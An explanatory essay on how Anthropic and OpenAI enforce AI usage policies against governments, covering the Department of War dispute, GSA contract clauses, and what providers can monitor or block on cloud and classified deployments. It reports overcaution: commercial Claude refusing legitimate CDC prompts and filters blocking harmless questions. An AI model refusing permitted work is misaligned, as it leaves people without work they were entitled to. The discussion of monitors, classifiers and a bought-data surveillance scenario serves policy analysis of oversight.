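# Enforcing AI usage policies against governments and political leaders

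## What a usage policy is and how governments come to use AI models

A usage policy is a set of rules that an AI company, or provider, writes about what people may and may not do with its models. Customers accept the rules as a condition of access. Most of the rules deal with private misuse such as fraud, malware or the sexual exploitation of children, but some forbid things that mainly governments and political leaders do, such as tracking critics or picking out content to censor. Those rules are awkward to apply to a government because it may be a large customer of the provider and may also write the laws the provider has to obey.

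Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, has a *Usage Policy* that applies to anyone who submits inputs to them. This includes people using the app, businesses that build Claude into their own software, customers who buy access through a cloud company, and the end users of whatever those customers build. A ministry that uses a contractor's Claude-based document-search tool can therefore fall under the policy without having signed anything with Anthropic. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, makes its usage policies part of the sales agreement. An organisation that signs up under OpenAI's *Business Terms* agrees to the policies, and the person who signs declares that they have authority to bind the organisation.

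Both companies forbid surveillance of individuals. Anthropic bars users from tracking a person's online activities, communications or associations without consent, and the ban also covers analysis of previously collected data. It also bars compiling dossiers to harass, intimidate or surveil people. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, forbids attempts to aggregate, monitor or profile people's private or sensitive information without their authorisation. Any use of OpenAI's services for national security, law enforcement or intelligence also requires the company's prior review and approval.

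Anthropic's usage policy includes no exception for people who hold public office, but the company may sign contracts with certain government customers (public bodies that use a model openly) that tailor the restrictions to the customer's mission and legal powers. Anthropic must first judge the remaining limits adequate. OpenAI also grants case-by-case exceptions, each for one approved partner and use. The published policy is therefore a default that a government's contract may change.

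### The steps of enforcement

Enforcement usually begins inside the conversation, when the model declines a request or a filter blocks the output. Anthropic notes that running into a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

The next step is a warning. OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account?* describes it as a notice, not a suspension, and says further violations may lead to restrictions or permanent deactivation. Restriction reduces the user's access without ending it (Anthropic mentions throttling and limiting). Suspension stops access while the matter is open, and termination ends access permanently. The remaining step is disclosure, where the provider tells the police or the public what it found.

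A provider does not have to follow these steps in order. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which deals mainly with users who may be planning violence, describes a shorter process. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained reviewers then read the flagged material in context. If they find an offence that merits a ban, OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately. It may also close the same person's other accounts and try to stop them opening new ones. The user can appeal. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, but this is of little help when the police are the user.

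Providers mostly disclose enforcement publicly through threat reports, which describe users they have banned for covert influence, hacking, surveillance or fraud. The stated aim of OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) is to help industry, governments and the public recognise and disrupt foreign attempts to manipulate debate. Almost every enforcement step after a model's refusal depends on the provider being able to see what the user did, which it often cannot do when the customer is a government.

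### How governments get access

Governments get access to AI models by several routes, and the route largely determines which of those steps remain possible. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a detailed history of one such relationship. The court issued it in August in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Department of War (the US Department of Defense's name since September 2025). US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the department began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partner companies. Other defence contractors sold products containing Claude to the government.

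In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a direct two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. In August, Anthropic and the federal General Services Administration announced that Claude Gov would be available to all three branches of government. Anthropic had been adjusting its rules for government customers for some time. Its *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes contractual exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis.

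Some agencies use the commercial product. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, did this in 2025 and found that Claude refused some of its prompts, although nobody had broken a rule. The model had protections that Anthropic had designed for the general public. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work.

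### Three layers of protection

The court described three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude, only some of which also exist on Claude Gov.

**Trained behaviour.** Anthropic trains Claude to follow human values and intentions more reliably, and as a result the model declines some requests. This layer is part of the model, so it still works on a network that Anthropic cannot reach. OpenAI also relies on this layer. In a statement on Amnesty International's website, OpenAI (2026) describes standards for its commercial models that aim to prevent them from facilitating mass domestic surveillance and persecution. But training is imperfect, and models sometimes respond in ways that conflict with their developers' goals. A model also has little information beyond the text and files it receives, so it generally can't check whether a user who mentions a warrant has one.

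**Safeguards** are software around the model that detects prohibited use and can sometimes block it. On the commercial Claude, they work in real time. Claude Gov has only a limited version, which records a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene or change what the model does. Anthropic has no access to the scores.

**The usage policy.** A usage policy is a contract, so it can cover things that no filter can recognise, such as what an agency does with an answer a month later. A breach gives the provider grounds to end access, but the policy cannot by itself prevent one. The court called the policy that applies to the Department of War "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic cannot enforce it technologically and cannot directly see how the department uses the model. Anthropic also cannot alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. It would probably have to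 learn of a breach from someone else, such as a contractor or a journalist.

According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI supplies its models to the department only through the cloud and runs its own safeguards there. OpenAI says this lets it verify independently that the department respects the limits on their use.

### Four kinds of powerful user

Providers deal with political power in at least four forms, which differ in how much the user can do to the provider in return.

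| User | Buys from the provider? | Regulates the provider? |
|---|---|---|
| Covert foreign operator, who works for another state and hides it | At most through ordinary accounts | Not in the provider's home country |
| Contractor working for a ruling party | Yes, as an ordinary business customer | No, though the client may |
| Open government customer | Yes, directly or through a contractor, sometimes on special terms | Yes, if it belongs to a state where the provider operates (the agency itself may have no such role) |
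| Leader acting in person | At most a personal subscription, but the leader's government may be a major buyer | Yes, through the powers of the office |

A provider has to work out who a user is from their accounts and prompts. This is called attribution, and it is often incomplete. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network on the messaging service Telegram and on X. The user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services Rybar could offer clients, and to edit a proposal for what looked like an election interference team in Africa. OpenAI could read the sales pitch, but it did not name the clients, and OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched it. A consultant working for an incumbent (a leader or party in office) might look much the same to the provider.

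### One request from four users

Suppose a user asks a model to gather social media posts about a demonstration and build a profile of each person who took part. Anthropic's ban on tracking people's online activities and associations without consent covers this. Someone doing this at scale would probably use an agent, which is a model that carries out tasks with tools. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* applies the same ban to agents. Anthropic permits aggregated or anonymised analysis, such as counting the posts without naming anyone.

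If the user is a covert foreign operator, the provider can ban the account immediately. OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes a similar case, in which accounts of likely Chinese origin used ChatGPT to debug code and write sales material for a tool that would, among other things, find online calls to attend human rights demonstrations and pass the results to Chinese authorities. OpenAI banned the accounts and published the case. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes a later case, in which users asked for a concept for a system to scrape posts by "key persons". The model gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but no method for collecting it, and OpenAI banned these accounts too.

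A provider loses little by imposing a ban of this kind, but the ban may not achieve much. The code in the 2025 case referred mostly to a model from Meta, a rival developer that lets anyone download its models, and OpenAI could not see whether anyone ever ran the tool. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes more generally that such users may turn to different models at different stages of their work.

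A provider can also refuse requests from a contractor for a ruling party, or ban the contractor and lose one business customer. The contractor might call the work market research. In some cases, the work's purpose alone could still breach OpenAI's policy, which prohibits political campaigning outright and requires approval for law enforcement uses. Disclosure is harder because naming the client means accusing an incumbent, possibly based on a few prompts.

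When a government agency is openly the customer, enforcement depends on its contract and on where the model runs. An agency using the commercial product might get a refusal and then a warning, like anyone else. On Claude Gov, the model might still refuse, but Anthropic could not see the prompt and so would have nothing to review. The agency may also believe that it is acting lawfully. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* infers from the Pentagon's position that the government considers domestic mass surveillance legal in some cases, even where a company would prohibit it.

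In its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, OpenAI declines to support domestic uses that retaliate against people for lawfully exercising their rights, which would seem to cover profiling protesters in order to punish them. If there is sustained or systemic misalignment with a partner, OpenAI's remedy is to narrow, suspend or end the partnership. That decision falls to executives and lawyers, unlike an account ban imposed after a reviewer reads a flagged conversation.

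A leader typing the request into a personal account is, in principle, the simplest of the four cases. Anthropic's policy applies to the leader as it does to any other user, and the provider could suspend the account just as easily. But unlike other users, the leader can respond through procurement or regulation, and can hand the job to an agency that has its own contract and a model the provider cannot observe.

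### Enforcing a rule and keeping it

All of these responses punish or prevent a breach. A provider can also come into conflict with a government by refusing to remove a rule from a contract. This differs from enforcement, which requires a term in force, conduct that broke it and some evidence of that conduct. A government that asks for a rule to be removed has done nothing wrong, and it can buy elsewhere if the provider refuses.

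In the protester example, an agency breaches its contract if it profiles demonstrators when the contract forbids it. If the agency instead asks beforehand for permission to do anything the law allows, it is proposing terms that the provider may reject. Agencies can also complain about a rule without breaking it. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America*, citing a report by the news site Semafor, described US law enforcement agencies that felt stifled by Anthropic's limits on surveillance.

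The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War was over whether Anthropic would keep its usage restrictions. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop all of them and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two, which covered lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It did not cut off the department's access, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

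In the court's account, the closest Anthropic came to enforcement was when, according to the department, one of its executives questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to a software vendor. The department identified no step that Anthropic took to stop that use, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, still accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. His accusation treats a contract term as though it gave Anthropic control over the model.

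A provider can keep a rule in place without seeing what the customer does, even on a classified network where it could detect almost nothing. Anthropic could insist on its two restrictions without any technical means of finding out whether the department followed them.

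## The rules written for government customers

Anthropic was loosening its rules for governments long before the Department of War asked it to drop them. By June 2024 it had written exceptions for government agencies doing foreign intelligence analysis. Its examples of permitted uses were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of military activity early enough for diplomats to try to prevent it. Anthropic kept its other restrictions for these agencies, including those on disinformation campaigns, censorship and the design or use of weapons.

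The public knows that exceptions exist but generally not who has them. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, an annotated copy of the policy, notes that Anthropic has no mechanism for disclosing the exceptions it grants. Someone who reads the ban on tracking people without their consent therefore can't tell whether it applies to a particular agency.

### The Department of War's terms

The lawsuit over the 2026 dispute made one set of government terms public. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the policy in force for the department in January 2026 permitted foreign intelligence analysis, certain intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations (breaking into or disrupting other people's computer systems). The 2024 exceptions had covered analysis. An ordinary customer who used Claude to break into someone's network could lose their account.

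The department's policy always included the two bans that Anthropic later refused to give up, one on lethal autonomous warfare and one on surveillance. Lethal autonomous warfare broadly means letting a machine choose and kill targets without a human decision. The surveillance ban covers only Americans.

For some time the department had no security objection to these terms. While they were in force, its counterintelligence agency spent 18 months vetting Anthropic and then gave it a Top Secret facility clearance. The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, which gives the department's staff access to commercial models. The department wanted its "all lawful uses" clause to cover its contractors and subcontractors as well. From December, Amodei exchanged draft contract language by email with Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research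 and Engineering.

### The January memorandum

The Department of War (2026) made this demand a general rule on 9 January, in a strategy memorandum from Hegseth to its senior leaders. He ordered the under secretary in charge of acquisition to take no more than 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services.

Most of the memorandum is about speed. Hegseth wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive requirements that are not in a statute. He mentions usage policies in only one sentence, which calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The sentence before it rules out models with ideological "tuning". The memorandum gives no example of an operation that a usage policy had delayed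 or prevented.

Hegseth's order covers far more than the two restrictions Anthropic refused to give up. For example, the new language would override a provider's ban on using its models to produce disinformation wherever the law allows the government to produce it. But "any lawful use" only gives the department permission, so a model trained to decline certain requests may still decline them. The provider would not necessarily be in breach, because it never promised that the model would answer.

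### Civilian agencies

In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many federal agencies buy through, proposed similar wording in a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The clause would give the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. It would also bar the system from refusing to produce an output or conduct an analysis because of the vendor's "discretionary policies".

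GSA added that this did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights (the numbers set during training). The draft would have overridden the usage policy, and probably any filter that enforced it, but not the model's trained behaviour. It isn't clear how a contractor could have separated the two in practice, since a user who gets a refusal often can't tell whether it came from a filter or from the model's training. The draft also made the contractor responsible for the compliance of any company whose model it used, even one with no government contract of its own. An agency and a vendor could still agree to revise the licence for a particular order.

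Contractors objected, and in June GSA published a revised draft for comment that removed both terms. According to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), the revised licence covered only the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order, and only the features of the commercial product needed to carry it out. Under the March draft, an agency that bought a chatbot to answer questions about pensions could also have used it to sort through protesters' posts, provided that this was lawful. Under the June draft, the agency would have needed a contract that covered that work.

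GSA became stricter about political bias at the same time. An executive order requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles". The March draft called for contractors to make "commercial efforts" to comply, while the June draft required them to "ensure" compliance. Pullin and colleagues, who advise contractors, thought this change mattered for any provider with built-in content moderation, and suggested that clients document cases where a model declined a government query.

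GSA issued the final clause in late September. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes it as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its own acquisition regulation before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately, and it took effect on 19 October. GSA had removed most of the language on unbiased AI, but contractors now had to use "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective when users ask for facts. Will's account of the changes since June does not mention the lawful-purpose licence being restored.

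GSA considered the Pentagon's wording for civilian contracts and then moved away from it, but kept other ways to put pressure on vendors. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause overrides a contractor's policies and terms of service where they conflict with it. A usage policy can otherwise still apply. The government may also test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time, whereas in the June draft a suspension lasted until the vendor had fixed a performance problem.

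Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Will (2026, *‘Hallelujah’*) that the final wording still leaves officials some room to "force the hand of a vendor", though less than the drafts did. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that officials could label some content ideological and then refuse to work with the company behind it. An agency might call a model's refusals of politically sensitive requests ideological, though neither objection is about usage policies as such.

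### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Department of War on 27 February 2026, the day Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic expired. Three days earlier, Hegseth had told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Yet OpenAI announced three "red lines" for its work with the department: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system. The first two were also Anthropic's. OpenAI said that several other leading developers generally shared these limits and that it had asked the department to offer every AI company the same terms.

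The contract language that OpenAI published is more qualified than the red lines. It starts by allowing the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law, operational requirements", and established safety and oversight protocols. The limits come after that:

- **Autonomous weapons.** The system will not independently direct them "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".
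- **High-stakes decisions.** The system will not take over decisions that require a human's approval "under the same authorities".
- **Surveillance.** The department may not use the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities". The authorities include the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA).
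- **Domestic law enforcement.** The department may not use the system for this except as the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the use of the military in policing, and other law permit.

Each of these limits depends on a rule that already bound the department. If the two sides had deleted all four limits and kept "all lawful purposes", most of the same uses would still have been off limits because they would have been unlawful. The exceptions are uses that break only the department's own policy. The contract makes these a breach of contract as well, but the department can rewrite its policy.

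*All Lawful Use*, an Astral Codex Ten commentary on the dispute, described critics who soon suspected that OpenAI's protections were weaker than the ones Anthropic had wanted, or even toothless, since Hegseth had just refused to concede the same points. OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified use, including Anthropic's. Its argument relied heavily on its technical controls and on cleared OpenAI staff working alongside the department. On contract wording alone, Anthropic's two bans were stricter, because neither depended on what the law required.

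OpenAI and the department amended the surveillance terms on 2 March. TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians* quoted OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying the original language had left "legitimate questions unanswered" about new ways AI could enable legal surveillance. Under the amended terms, the department may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals. The terms also state that the department understands this to rule out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of them, including by buying or using "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

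The second sentence matters most because it forbids a practice that may well be lawful. Usage policies impose limits of this kind, and Hegseth's memorandum was supposed to get rid of them. Yet the department was evidently willing to accept at least one from OpenAI within two months of the memorandum.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services. This exclusion is not among the clauses that OpenAI quoted, but the company says that serving those agencies would require a new agreement. The Intercept (2026) found the company's messaging that week muddled and thought it raised further questions about how far OpenAI would go along with the government.

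OpenAI published the passages it considered relevant. They do not define surveillance or say how to settle disagreements about what counts as it, so an outsider cannot tell how the agreement handles either. Public disputes can reveal such details, but there may be fewer of them. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may become more careful about publicising disagreements with the department after a federal appeals court upheld the department's removal of Anthropic. That removal was made under a different statute from the one in the district court case.

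### Who decides what is lawful

A provider that writes a usage policy also gets to interpret it first. If Anthropic thinks a customer has broken its ban on mass surveillance, it can say so and threaten to end access, and the customer can dispute its reading. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the government's lawyers make the first judgement, usually before the provider knows the question has come up. A provider that disagrees has to argue that the government broke the law, which is harder than arguing that it broke the usage policy. The relevant facts and legal advice may also be classified.

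The right to end a contract is harder to use when the term in question only repeats the law. OpenAI says it could terminate its agreement if the department violated the terms. To do so over such a term, OpenAI would first have to conclude that the department had acted illegally, and the department would presumably have a legal opinion that said otherwise.

The two sides can also agree on a term but mean different things by it. OpenAI reported that the department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to conduct it. Tech Policy Press inferred from the department's position that the government thinks some mass surveillance is legal. Both could be right if the department applies the term only to surveillance that is already illegal. The department would then not count buying data on millions of people as mass surveillance, even if a provider did.

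What counts as "lawful" also changes with the law. Congress can pass a new surveillance statute, a president can replace an executive order, and the department can revise its own directives. Each of these steps can narrow or widen what the government may do with the model, without any negotiation with the provider. The department has the most direct control over its own policies, and Hegseth's memorandum shows how readily it might change them. In it, he told officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new strategy, and the Barrier Removal Board's authority to waive non-statutory requirements seems to cover most departmental policy.

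OpenAI says it has dealt with this. It says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so use of its models must still meet the current standards if the rules change later. This explanation appears in the questions and answers on OpenAI's page, but not in the contract language it quoted. One quoted clause supports it by citing the department's directive on autonomous weapons by date (25 January 2023). The other references are less clear. "Applicable law" and "Department policy" are undated, and the "1978" after FISA's name is the year Congress first passed the act, which it has amended many times. If the department relaxed its policy on human control, it could argue that the new policy governs, and OpenAI would have to point to its own reading of the agreement.

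A provider's ordinary policy can also contain a standard based on law. Gizmodo noted in 2025 that OpenAI's public policy restricted the "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which might still allow legal monitoring. An agency could read "unauthorized" as "without legal authority", while the person it was monitoring would probably read it as "without my permission". Anthropic's ban on tracking people without their consent leaves less room for the agency's reading, because a law that allows monitoring does not mean the people monitored have consented.

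### An example with bought data

The difference is clearest with data that the government buys. Samir Jain, vice president of policy at the Center for Democracy & Technology, said in Fortune's *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) that US authorities can lawfully buy commercially available information from data brokers, which collect and sell records about people. If an agency buys enough of this information and analyses it with an AI system, Jain said, the result may in effect be mass surveillance of Americans, which the law does not currently prohibit.

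Suppose a military command wants to know whether anyone is watching one of its bases. It buys a year of location records, collected from phone apps by a broker, for every phone that came within a mile of the fence. The records identify phones by number and contain no names. A model works out where each phone is at night, matches those places to a list of addresses the command has also bought, and writes a short profile of each likely owner. It then ranks the owners by how often they came near the base and what else they did. The results might include a foreign agent, but they would also include delivery drivers, people walking their dogs and everyone who attended a demonstration at the gate.

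A team of analysts could have done the same work before, but so slowly that they would probably have looked at a few dozen phones, which protected most of the others. A model could profile all of them, and on Jain's account of the law, the command would need no new legal power to use one this way. Whether the command may do this then depends on which set of terms it is working under.

| Terms | May the command run the analysis? |
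|---|---|
| Anthropic's public usage policy | No. The ban on tracking people without consent also covers data that someone has already collected |
| Anthropic's policy for the department | No, if profiling everyone near the base counts as mass surveillance of Americans |
| An "all lawful uses" clause with no other limit | Yes, if Jain is right about the law |
| OpenAI's terms of 27 February 2026 | Probably. They bar only "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, and tie even that to existing law |
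| OpenAI's terms after 2 March 2026 | No, if the command is tracking Americans deliberately |

Jain works for an advocacy group, and a government lawyer might describe the law differently. But OpenAI took the gap seriously enough to amend its contract within days.

The amendment still leaves some room for surveillance of Americans. The new terms prohibit "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking, but the command in the example, which profiled thousands of Americans because their phones were in the data, could reply that it was looking for foreign agents. The department's lawyers would be the first to decide whether that counts as deliberate. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic raised a closely related worry in its emails to the department, that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended".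 A ban that depends on the user's intention would not obviously cover that extra collection.

Anthropic's own wording has a different weakness, which is that "mass" has no obvious threshold. The command could argue that the people near one base are too few to count. A ban on any use of bought data to identify Americans would be easier to apply than either company's term, but it would also rule out searches few people would object to, such as checking whether a known foreign agent's phone had been near the base.

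### Why each side wanted its wording

The department's main argument was about control. At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the department's other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over it. A commander who plans an operation around a model needs to know beforehand that it will be available throughout. If the contract contains an unclear limit, someone has to decide during the operation whether the next step crosses it, and may feel obliged to ask the vendor. Military lawyers already have to judge whether an operation is lawful, so a lawful-use clause adds no further test.

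A standard clause would also make suppliers easier to replace. The Department of War wanted systems whose components it could swap at commercial speed, which would be harder if each model had its own list of forbidden uses. A unit that switched to another provider's model would have to check its plans against the new list. This is a reasonable concern for an organisation that wants three million people to use these tools, and it applies to harmless restrictions as much as to important ones.

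The veto argument fits Anthropic's conduct less well. In a public statement on 26 February, Amodei said that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations or tried to limit its technology "in an ad hoc manner". A ban that both sides sign in advance is also more predictable than a veto, since the department knows about it before it starts planning. The objection still has some force because nobody can foresee every case, and a fixed ban may cover an operation that neither side had in mind when it signed.

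Anthropic gave different reasons for its two bans. It told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that mistakes could have grave consequences. Amodei wrote on 15 January that Anthropic had proposed the limits because it knew how its models behave and fail, not to second-guess how the department runs operations. A developer is likely to know about failures that a customer's tests would miss, even though the directive on autonomous weapons requires the department to test them itself. The department was also openly willing to take risks, since Hegseth accepted in his memorandum that the dangers of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment" (a model not quite doing what its developers or users want).

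Anthropic's argument on surveillance was partly about reliability but mostly about the law. It believed that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address", so a promise to obey existing law would not prevent them. This is a judgement about policy, on which engineers have no special authority. The department could fairly say that Congress should close any gap in the law. Anthropic could answer that Congress had not done so, and that until it did, the company would be supplying the tool for such surveillance.

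These reasons imply that different changes could end the two bans. Better models could eventually remove Anthropic's stated objection to autonomous weapons, and testing could show when that had happened. Better models make the surveillance problem worse because they can extract more information from the same purchased data, but new legislation could resolve that objection.

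## What a provider can see and block

Whatever a contract's wording, the provider has to find out when a government breaks it. Whether it can depends mostly on who operates the computers the model runs on. The operator normally keeps the logs of prompts and answers, decides which safeguards run alongside the model, and can switch the model off.

Governments reach models by six main routes. The table gives the usual arrangement on each, which a contract can change.

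| Route | Who holds the logs? | Who runs the safeguards? | Can the provider suspend access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | The provider | The provider | Yes, one account at a time |
| Direct programming access | The provider, and the agency for its own software | The provider (the agency may add its own) | Yes, but probably for the whole agency |
| Cloud reseller | The cloud company or the agency | The cloud company, the provider or both | Often only with the cloud company's help |
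| Defence contractor's platform | The contractor or the agency | The contractor, plus any that come with its own access to the model | Only by cutting off the contractor, if the model runs where the provider can reach it |
| Classified network | For Claude Gov, the government and its contractors | Claude Gov has a monitor that Anthropic cannot read; OpenAI says it runs its own safeguards | Anthropic cannot; OpenAI has at least a contractual right to |
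| Downloaded weights | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model, if anyone | No |

### From the app to the downloaded model

When an official types a question into a consumer app, the question travels to the provider's servers. A filter there can check it before the model answers, and check the answer before the official sees it. The provider can store both. Access through an API works similarly, except that an agency's own software sends the prompts. They may all arrive under one account that serves thousands of staff, so the provider often can't tell which official wrote which prompt. Suspending the account would also cut off staff who had done nothing wrong.

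Providers have blocked foreign users where they had this kind of control. In the 26 February statement in which Amodei rejected the department's terms, Anthropic said it had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. It said it had also shut down party-sponsored cyberattacks that tried to abuse Claude.

When a cloud company resells a model, the model runs in that company's data centres, and the provider sees only what their agreement allows. According to Nextgov's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025), government customers could use two earlier Claude models this way, through Amazon Web Services. An intermediary can also cut off access for its own reasons. GSA offers models to other agencies through a service called USAi. On 27 February, when President Trump ordered agencies to stop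 using Claude, GSA told them that USAi would immediately suspend every Anthropic model.

A defence contractor's platform puts one more company between the provider and the official. Anthropic served US agencies through Palantir, which makes data-analysis software. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* reported in March 2026 that the military was using Claude extensively in the Iran war through Palantir's Maven system. Such software often adds documents and instructions to what the official typed, so a provider might struggle to work out what the official wanted even if it received every prompt.

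A government that downloads a model's weights can run the model on its own machines, leave out the filters and retrain the model to refuse less. The developer's licence may forbid some uses, but the developer has no logs to check for breaches and no account to close.

### What Anthropic can see on Claude Gov

When Claude Gov runs on a classified network, Anthropic can see and block little more than it could with a downloaded model. The monitor only records risk scores, and according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic can read neither the scores nor the prompts. If an analyst loaded the location records of everyone who came near a military base and asked for a profile of each person, the monitor might give the request a high score, but the model would still answer unless its training led it to decline. The score would stay with the department and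 would matter only if someone there looked at it.

In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April, Anthropic told a federal appeals court that once a partner has deployed the model for military operations, the company cannot operate or read any classifiers (programs that sort prompts or answers by type) or probes (tools that measure activity inside a model). Anthropic can influence how the model behaves for the department only before deployment, and afterward it has only the usage policy to rely on.

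Amodei told the department that he knew of no case in which the restrictions had obstructed a military operation. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Anthropic would probably have heard of such a case only if the department or a contractor had reported it. For the same reason, Anthropic could not say whether the department had ever broken the restrictions.

A provider in this position can still ask how its model is being used, but the government held that against Anthropic too. At a hearing on 30 July, which Parloff (2026) reported live in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, the judge wanted to know what an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. The government's lawyer, James Harlow, said the question was not suitable for the public record. He argued that no company executive should question how and why the military was using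 the company's technology, and said that merely being asked had concerned the contractor. If officials treat such questions as a sign of hostility, contractors will probably answer fewer of them, and Anthropic has few other ways to learn what happens on a classified network.

The department also complained that it might have had to call Anthropic in real time to get an exception to one of the company's red lines. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the department this at a meeting on 4 December 2025. Anthropic denies ever seeking an approval role in operations. The department could reasonably object to such an arrangement, since an officer who followed it would have had to wait for an answer. But Anthropic could not have enforced it, because an officer who went ahead without calling would have left no trace that the company could see.

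### Refusals that travel with the model

Of Anthropic's three layers of protection, only trained refusals work on every route in the table. Training changes a model's weights, so anyone who copies the model also copies its tendency to refuse. The refusals last until someone retrains the model.

They are also the limit most likely to interfere with legitimate work. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The court did not describe the prompts, but a disease agency presumably asks about dangerous pathogens fairly often, and a product for the general public has good reason to be careful with such questions. The court found nothing to suggest that the CDC thought Anthropic had introduced the limits maliciously or negligently, or that the agency was unhappy with how Anthropic resolved the problem.

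Harlow still relied on the incident at the July hearing. He said that a guardrail had stopped the CDC from doing something it was allowed to do, and that the department feared the same thing happening when the lives of soldiers and civilians were at risk. The judge pointed out that the CDC had been using the commercial model. That is a good answer to the suggestion that Anthropic had done something wrong, and Claude Gov exists partly to avoid such refusals, since Anthropic trained it to work with classified material that the commercial model may refuse. But the judge's point only partly answers Harlow's worry, because an accidental refusal in the middle of an operation leaves a unit no better off than a deliberate one.

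These errors are common enough to matter. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay about a commercial model Anthropic released in 2026, notes that Claude's refusals and its classifiers have both tended to block harmless requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* cites the question "What is protein?" as an example of how strict the same model's filters were.

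A mistaken refusal is also harder to fix on a classified network. Anthropic would first have to hear about the problem from the customer. It can adjust a filter on its own servers without changing the model, but it cannot patch a Claude model like ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which the department then has to test and install.

Anthropic can reduce these problems by training a government model to refuse less, but this weakens the only protection that still works when no one is monitoring its use. A model that readily summarises intelligence files on foreign agents would probably also summarise a file on protesters if the user called the protesters foreign agents.

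### OpenAI's controls and the "safety theater" memo

OpenAI said its agreement with the Department of War avoided this dependence on refusals and contract terms. It criticised other developers for reducing or removing their safeguards and relying mainly on usage policies in national security work. Six months later, the district court's findings on Claude Gov largely supported that description.

OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over the safeguards it runs in the cloud, including classifiers that it updates itself. It does not supply models without safety training, and it does not put them on edge devices, such as a computer inside a drone. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. OpenAI said it had previously stayed out of classified work because it did not think its safeguards were ready.

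The cloud-only rule probably does most to prevent autonomous weapons. A drone that must keep flying and choosing targets while an enemy jams its radio needs a model on board, and OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need one. But a weapon with a working data link could take its instructions from a model in a data centre. OpenAI depends on its classifiers, its staff and the contract to prevent that.

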